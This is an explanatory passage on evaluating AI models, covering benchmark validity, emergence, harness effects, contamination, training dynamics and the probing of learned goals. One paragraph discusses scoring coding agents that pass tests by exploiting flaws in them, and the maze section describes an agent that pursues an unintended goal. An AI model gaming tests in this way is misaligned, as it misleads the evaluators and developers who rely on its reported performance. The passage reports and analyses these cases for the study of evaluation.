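The o3 researchers used scores to infer motives, but developers more often use them to infer abilities, such as mathematical reasoning or programming. A score measures how a model performed on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, so inferring a general ability from it requires further evidence.

### From answers to a claimed ability

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A program checks the final number in each of a model's answers, and the score is the fraction that are correct. Anyone can check the score by repeating this procedure, but it is harder to check the usual claim that a high-scoring model is good at mathematical reasoning.

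*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps behind a claim based on a benchmark score. The benchmark's designers start with a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. They choose a task to represent it (solving word problems) and a metric to score the task (exact match with the correct answer), then use the scores to make a claim about the phenomenon. A problem at any step can make the claim wrong. For example, a model might reason well but misread the question, or it might remember the answer from training.

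Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. As evidence of validity, they check that the test covers all the important aspects of the trait and that its scores predict behaviour outside the test. They also check that its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different traits (discriminant validity).

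Bean and colleagues reviewed how well designers of language-model benchmarks attend to this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
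| Used exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. In 27 per cent of the papers, the designers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can make a test narrower than it looks. For example, examiners who ban calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

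These percentages are approximate, because two experts who examined the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim being made, since the same scores can support a narrow claim but not a broad one.

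### How the metric shapes the picture

Exact match gives an answer with one wrong digit the same mark as nonsense. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p²⁰:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
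| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

If each model in a series were slightly more accurate per token than the last, the exact-match score would stay near zero at first and then climb steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily throughout.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of the apparent jumps came from the metric.

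"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports arithmetic tests on four models from the GPT-3 family, which examined whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped between model sizes, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens. Part of the jump also came from small tests. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it looks unable to do the task at all. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

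The researchers then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers also created a sudden jump in ability on purpose. The accuracy of a series of digit classifiers rose smoothly with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a network got credit only for classifying every digit in a set correctly.

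Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

In the most detailed reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of text and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

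Du and colleagues checked the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve even when models are no better at identifying the correct option. For a question with four options, this version of the score sums the squared errors in all four probabilities. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better, though its probabilities contain no more information about the answer. A continuous metric can therefore make progress look smoother than it is, just as exact match can make it look more sudden.

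The two sides disagree less than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two properties of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability. Du and colleagues found a threshold followed by gradual improvement, which supports unpredictability but not sharpness. Nobody could have predicted the improvement from only the exam scores of the models above the threshold.

Other researchers also argue that sharp jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that discontinuities remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks after a change of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. Counting wrong digits may be the best way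 to forecast progress in addition, but an accountant needs every digit of a sum to be right. A jump on a single metric is therefore weak evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

### The model is only part of what a benchmark tests

A language model cannot take most modern tests by itself. It needs a harness, a program that presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. The harness can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

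ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
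|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected the score more than any change in reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is reasonable. It trains and deploys its models with these settings,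 so the standard harness tests them under conditions that differ from their training.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Problems start when people compare a score from one with a score from the other. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including its own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. In that harness, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

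Harnesses affect scores in programming too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. An agent writes a change to the code, and the project's tests decide whether it solves the problem. The agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model tools and organises its work. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published results of 134 submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 149, while the best 30 submissions were all within 44 problems of one another.

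We cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold, because one of two scaffolds did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other did better with GPT-4o. The submissions came from different teams and dates, so some of the differences may come from each team's effort. The question is also hard to study from the leaderboard because fewer than half of the submissions had a single usable model label.

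Evaluators also have to decide how to score an agent that cheats. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 programming tasks, but 25 of those passes come from exploiting a flaw in the tests. Its score is 60 per cent if the evaluators accept every pass, 35 per cent if they count cheating as failure, and 47 per cent if they discard the 25 tasks. The 60 per cent figure measures how often the agent passes the tests, and the 35 per cent figure measures how often it solved a task honestly. The lower figure may understate how often it could have done so, because it might have solved some of the 25 tasks if it had not found the flaw.

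### Contaminated, flawed and saturated benchmarks

Contamination occurs when a model encounters benchmark data during training. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a.

A model that has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a test, and would get 60 per cent of new questions right, scores 72 per cent. That score is accurate for this test, but it overstates how well the model would do on a new one.

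This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers collect training text from the Internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks. Bean and colleagues add that when many groups compete on one benchmark, they keep the methods that raise its score, so methods come to suit that benchmark even if no model trains on its questions. Designers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret or generating new ones for each test. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

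Liu and colleagues looked for contamination on SWE-bench Verified by testing whether the ten best submissions did better on older problems, which have had more chances to appear in training data. They detected no effect of age. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the test would not detect contamination that affected old and new problems equally.

Some benchmark tasks are faulty. A test may reject a correct solution because it checks for a detail missing from the task description, or accept a wrong solution because it checks too little. Liu and colleagues cite an automated audit that found quality problems in over a quarter of tasks. Removing those tasks changed the ranking of agents and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent.

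A sound benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum, or to one another, for the benchmark to separate them. The ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 problems and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 problems could distinguish them.

The top two submissions each solved 396 problems, including 378 that both solved and 18 that the other did not. To compare two submissions, Liu and colleagues counted the problems that only one of them solved and tested whether the split was more uneven than chance would explain. Among the best 30, they could not distinguish any submission from the one ranked next to it. Neighboring submissions might still differ in ability, but the leaderboard does not contain enough evidence to order them.

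Saturation depends on the models as well as the benchmark. The 285 problems that all ten leaders solved were good at separating submissions across the period from 2023 to 2025. On a larger set of 2,294 problems, where the submissions varied far more in ability, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

### What one number can predict

For all these faults, scores on different benchmarks agree far too well to be mostly noise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this agreement to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI applies their method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

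score = sigmoid(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that says how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. A steep slope means that the tasks are of similar difficulty, so models pass from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short range of capability.

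As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences on the scale affect the predictions. Stretching the whole scale also leaves the predictions unchanged if the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

For WinoGrande, the formula gives 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it would give 1.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 50 per cent for GPT-5. The same difference in capability appears as 10 points on one benchmark and 48 on the other, so a gap in points means little without the name of the benchmark.

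They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark, and only about a fifth of the possible combinations had one. The predictions were fairly accurate for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81.

A stricter test is to predict something outside the data. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. The line predicted well, with an R² of 0.85, while single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62. Each doubling of the time horizon went with a rise of about 0.19 in capability. This is good evidence that benchmark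 scores carry general information, but the time horizon is also a test result, so predicting it does not show how useful a model will be at work.

A single number leaves out what a model is especially good or bad at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, while Google's Gemini models did roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

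The common factor behind the scores could reflect model size rather than a general ability like general intelligence in people. Two tests can correlate because a third variable affects both. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, for example, those who run faster also tend to read better, because they are older. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in standard analyses of benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size.

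To separate size from capability, Kearns built a model in which size influences several capabilities, and these influence scores, with some measurement error. He fitted it to scores from a leaderboard of open models, whose sizes are known. The dominant factor disappeared, and the capabilities predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set better than a method that ignores measurement error. The correlation between scores is still just as useful for prediction, but convergent validity is easy to show, because two reasoning tests will agree if larger models simply do better on both. Discriminant validity is therefore more informative. It requires a reasoning test to agree more with other reasoning tests than with, say, tests of memorised facts.

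### From a score to a mechanism

A model can earn a high score by a method that has little to do with the ability the test is named for. In shortcut learning, a system learns to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that relies only on the ground will get 95 per cent of the pictures right. It will also score 95 per cent on test pictures from the same collection, however many there are, but 5 per cent on pictures with the backgrounds swapped.

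Researchers can test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut by changing the shortcut while keeping the correct answer the same, much like moving the coin in CoinRun. They have done this with language models by rewording questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems, and Kearns cites several studies in which such changes greatly altered performance. These tests can reveal a shortcut that someone has thought of, but a model may rely on others that no one has considered.

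Another approach is to remove the component thought to be responsible for the score. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews attempts to use language models in place of specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and time series. In one case it discusses, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasting systems. The much smaller systems that remained performed as well or better, so the original scores could not have been due to the language model.

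Measurements of a network's internals may add information that benchmark scores leave out. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such measurements and applies them to eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The first is the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reaches as it reads more of a text. The other two, effective rank and participation ratio, describe how evenly the variation in a model's activations is spread over the available directions. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activations varied along far fewer directions. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the two models use different internal strategies.

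This inference is weaker than it looks. The first measurement comes from the model's output probabilities, so it is not about its internals at all. The other two come from the last layer, where, as Roeder and colleagues' theorem implies, networks with identical outputs can still differ by a linear map. Take a network whose activations vary equally in two directions. Its participation ratio is

(v₁ + v₂)² / (2 × (v₁² + v₂²)) = 1,

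where v₁ and v₂ are the variances in the two directions. Now make the activations three times as large in the first direction, and shrink the output vectors to compensate. The variances become 9 and 1, and the ratio falls to 0.61, yet every prediction stays the same. A difference in this ratio may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Chakraborty and colleagues compared each of the three measurements with each of three benchmarks and found correlations between −0.32 and −0.75. Only one was statistically significant, even before correcting for nine comparisons. They conclude that the measurements and the scores carry related but distinct information. But with eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant, so eight models are too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from a strong one.

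A measurement adds information about a model only if it predicts behaviour better than simpler facts about the model do. Chakraborty and colleagues found that models with lower uncertainty did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with a rank correlation of −0.80. These were mostly the larger models, and once the researchers controlled for size, the correlation shrank to −0.29 and was no longer significant. The measurements correlated more clearly with performance on two new tasks, one on ambiguous sentences and one on patterns of symbols, but the researchers had designed these tasks to match the measurements. The correlation for ambiguous sentences also varied from −0.44 to −0.87, depending on how much text the models read when the researchers measured their uncertainty.

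Testing more models, including several of the same size, could show whether such measurements predict anything that size and ordinary scores do not. Even if they do, they would be closer to another score than to an explanation, because we can know that a model's activations vary along few directions without knowing which computation produces its answers.

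## What do loss curves miss during training?

Benchmark scores mostly describe finished models. During training, developers usually watch the loss curve, which plots average loss against the amount of training. The curve is usually smooth, even when the network is changing abruptly.

### How averaging hides change

Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0, the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.003 nats. Opposite changes can also cancel. If the loss falls by 0.2 nats on a tenth of the tokens and rises by 0.2 on another tenth, the average stays the same.

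Larger changes can disappear too, because many sharp drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve, as Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. To find the drops, they tracked the loss on individual tokens and split each change among directions in which the parameters had moved. A direction's share is roughly the slope of the token's loss in that direction times the distance moved. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

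The first test used a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. When the output digits were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer but did not isolate carrying. At most 51 per cent of the digits in any group involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, 97 per cent of the digits in one group did. More than a third of the new groups also had a sharp change after the average loss had levelled off.

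Kangaslahti and colleagues found that, in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the loss on some groups of examples rose while the loss on others fell. For example, along one direction in parameter space, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as list items. Their method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small models.

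Opposing changes in loss across examples may also slow training as a whole. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of language models improves much more slowly after an early point in training. They attribute this to examples with opposing gradients, where an update that lowers the loss on some examples raises it on others.

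### Grokking

A network's internal workings can also change while its loss hardly changes on any set of examples. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, tested it on the rest, and used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The test loss also dropped suddenly, so the jump did not occur just because accuracy scores each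 answer as either right or wrong.

They worked out what the finished network does. It uses a form of the Clock algorithm, which places numbers around circles and adds their angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so a higher frequency takes the numbers around the circle more times. After adding the two inputs' angles, the network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

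which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer's total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

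Interventions supported this account. Removing any one key frequency from the network's output scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues then defined two measures for earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output scores keep only the key frequencies (and a constant), which shows how well the circular algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely affect the loss of a network that has memorised its training data, but should sharply increase the loss of one that relies on the circular algorithm.

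| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first period, the network memorises the training pairs. In the second, the training and test losses stay flat while the circular algorithm forms. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly uses the key frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised. Test loss drops only in the third period, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. The circular algorithm solves the task with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

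At epoch 5,000, someone who saw only the training and test loss curves would have concluded that the network had memorised its data and stopped learning. The sum of the squared weights was falling steadily by then, and anyone could have measured it, but it would not have shown what was forming inside the network.

### Why these measures came afterwards

To calculate restricted or excluded loss, researchers need to know the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by reverse-engineering the trained network. The measures would be useless for a network that had learned a different method. Barez and colleagues say researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that they could not have predicted when the test loss would drop.

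Knowing the mechanism can help predict what happens in other training runs. One explanation of grokking is that a memorising solution competes with a general one that needs smaller weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising when trained further on much less data.

Grokking also depends on the training set-up. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the test loss fell along with the training loss. It is less clear what would count as grokking in a language model. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier pre-training work did not directly apply the original comparison between training and held-out examples to downstream tests. The paper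 instead looks for delayed generalisation on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar.

### Induction heads

Sometimes an internal change, such as the formation of induction heads, is widespread enough to show in the average loss. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier, the head makes "leys" more likely after the next "Durs". This takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second, the induction head itself, finds an earlier token marked with the current one and makes that token more likely to come next.

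Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as how much lower its loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump, the only place where the loss briefly began to fall faster.

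The average loss still hid changes in opposite directions. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the bump. The model became much better at completing repeated uses of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The bump alone could not have shown this pattern, or that induction heads were involved.

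Experiments on small models support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer transformers can't form induction heads, which normally need a second layer, and they showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the changes happen at the same time. With only about 15 checkpoints per model, other mechanisms might have formed in the same period.

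### The local learning coefficient

Researchers want to detect such changes without first knowing what to look for. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's complexity introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023). The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings do the same thing.

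The coefficient describes the region of parameter settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region, approximately as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

if we ignore a logarithmic factor that changes more slowly. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

The model with two weights from earlier has zero loss wherever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With squared error, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip along this line. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the data fixed both weights, the region would be a small oval with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Dividing ε by 100 would shrink the strip to a tenth of its area and the oval to a hundredth. A solution with a lower λ is more degenerate, meaning its parameters can change in more ways without affecting the loss.

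λ differs from flatness in the usual sense. Making the loss rise more steeply on both sides of the line narrows the strip but leaves λ at ½. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameter coordinates.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers estimate λ from a checkpoint, a loss function and a set of data. Starting at the checkpoint's parameters, a program takes many small random steps, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the start. The estimate is

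λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where n is the number of examples and β sets the strength of the pull towards low loss. If many nearby settings work equally well, the loss barely rises during the walk and the estimate is low.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this estimate in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model learned in each stage.

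| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

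They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to continue a series of numerical examples that followed a linear rule. It first learned to ignore the examples, then to infer the rule from them. In the next two stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The average loss didn't reveal this problem because it kept falling.

In both models, the estimate divided training into stages without prior knowledge of a mechanism. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. The estimate did not identify what changed in each stage, though, and researchers who already know about induction heads are more likely to look for them. Hoogland and colleagues present the two models as case studies and have not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. In some stages the estimate fell, which suggests the model became simpler, and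 existing theories do not fully explain why.

### The loss kernel

The local learning coefficient gives one number for a whole network or component. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same kind of random walk to compare individual inputs. The method takes a trained network, its training data and a set of inputs. It records the loss on every input at each step of the walk, then calculates how strongly the losses on each pair of inputs rise and fall together. If the same small changes to the weights affect the losses on two inputs in the same way, the network probably processes those inputs similarly.

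They first tested the method on a transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated 10,000 inputs into a group for each operation, plus a small group for the trivial case of dividing zero. Losses on addition and division problems varied almost independently, as the theory predicts for separate mechanisms. However, the researchers had not established that this network used separate mechanisms. They had also given each operation its own input tokens, so some weights could affect only one operation, whatever mechanisms the network learned.

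The larger test used the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 photographs. Photographs whose losses varied together often shared a texture, colour, shape or subject. The broad grouping matched WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places dogs under mammals and mammals under animals. During training, animals first separated from objects, then dogs formed a group, and finer distinctions followed. The match with WordNet makes it plausible that the kernel reflects how the data is organised, but it does not identify the computation that the grouped photographs share.

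*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies a related method to language models. The method groups tokens by role as well as identity. For example, it separates opening quotation marks from closing ones.

### A test on a larger language model

Researchers have estimated learning coefficients or related quantities for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a reward model with 9 billion. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) states that none of these studies could check the results against an independently identified mechanism.

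They ran such a check on Pythia-1B, using 154 checkpoints from its training. The task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. Using only interventions, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit (the group of connected components) that does this. Removing the information about which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random information of the same size barely affected it.

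At the final checkpoint, the learning coefficient and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, so the agreement may depend on the artificial task.

Ji and colleagues also asked whether changes in geometry coincide with changes in a component's importance. They measured how much the predictions change, on average, when a component's parameters change slightly. Changes in this sensitivity had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced each component's effect with the typical effect across the model. The measure therefore mostly followed a trend that the components shared.

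The number of directions the data constrain is closer to the learning coefficient, and it was more specific to each component. Changes in this number had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the components inside it, which did the task. As the circuit's components became more important, their effects grew along directions that were already constrained, so the number hardly changed.

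The study also found that the usual random walk, with standard settings, moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate did not describe the model's immediate surroundings. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the estimate depend mostly on the pull and hardly on the loss. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by making only small changes that preserved the predictions. They did not repeat the earlier experiments on small transformers, where Hoogland and colleagues had reported stable estimates with a strong enough pull.

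## Can looking inside a network reveal what it is pursuing?

Measures such as the learning coefficient can show that a network has changed, but not what it aims at. To find a learned goal, researchers have to identify particular variables inside the network and work out what they do.

### What would count as finding a learned goal

If a probe could read the coin's position from the activations of the CoinRun agent that ran past it, this would show that the network represents where the coin is. But an agent that avoided coins would also need that information. Stronger evidence of what an agent is pursuing would be an internal variable that tracks the target as it moves, guides the agent's actions across varied situations, and redirects the agent when researchers change the variable.

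Some systems may pursue a goal without having an internal variable that represents it. A network could reach the same outcome in many situations through separate reflexes, and researchers would then find no single place where it encodes the goal.

### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

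The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the agent's choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit. The agent therefore appears to have at least two goals, and the maze affects which one it follows.

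About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position, but also carry some other information.

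The researchers could also steer the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often ignored the cheese and headed for the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure how well they could steer the agent, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those probabilities per step, the agent would go straight to a target ten steps away only 1.3 or 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

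The 11 channels track a target, and editing them partly redirects the agent, but they may encode where the cheese is rather than where the agent should go. An edit could then make the network represent the cheese in the wrong place while leaving its goal unchanged. The channels also account for only one of the agent's two apparent goals.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

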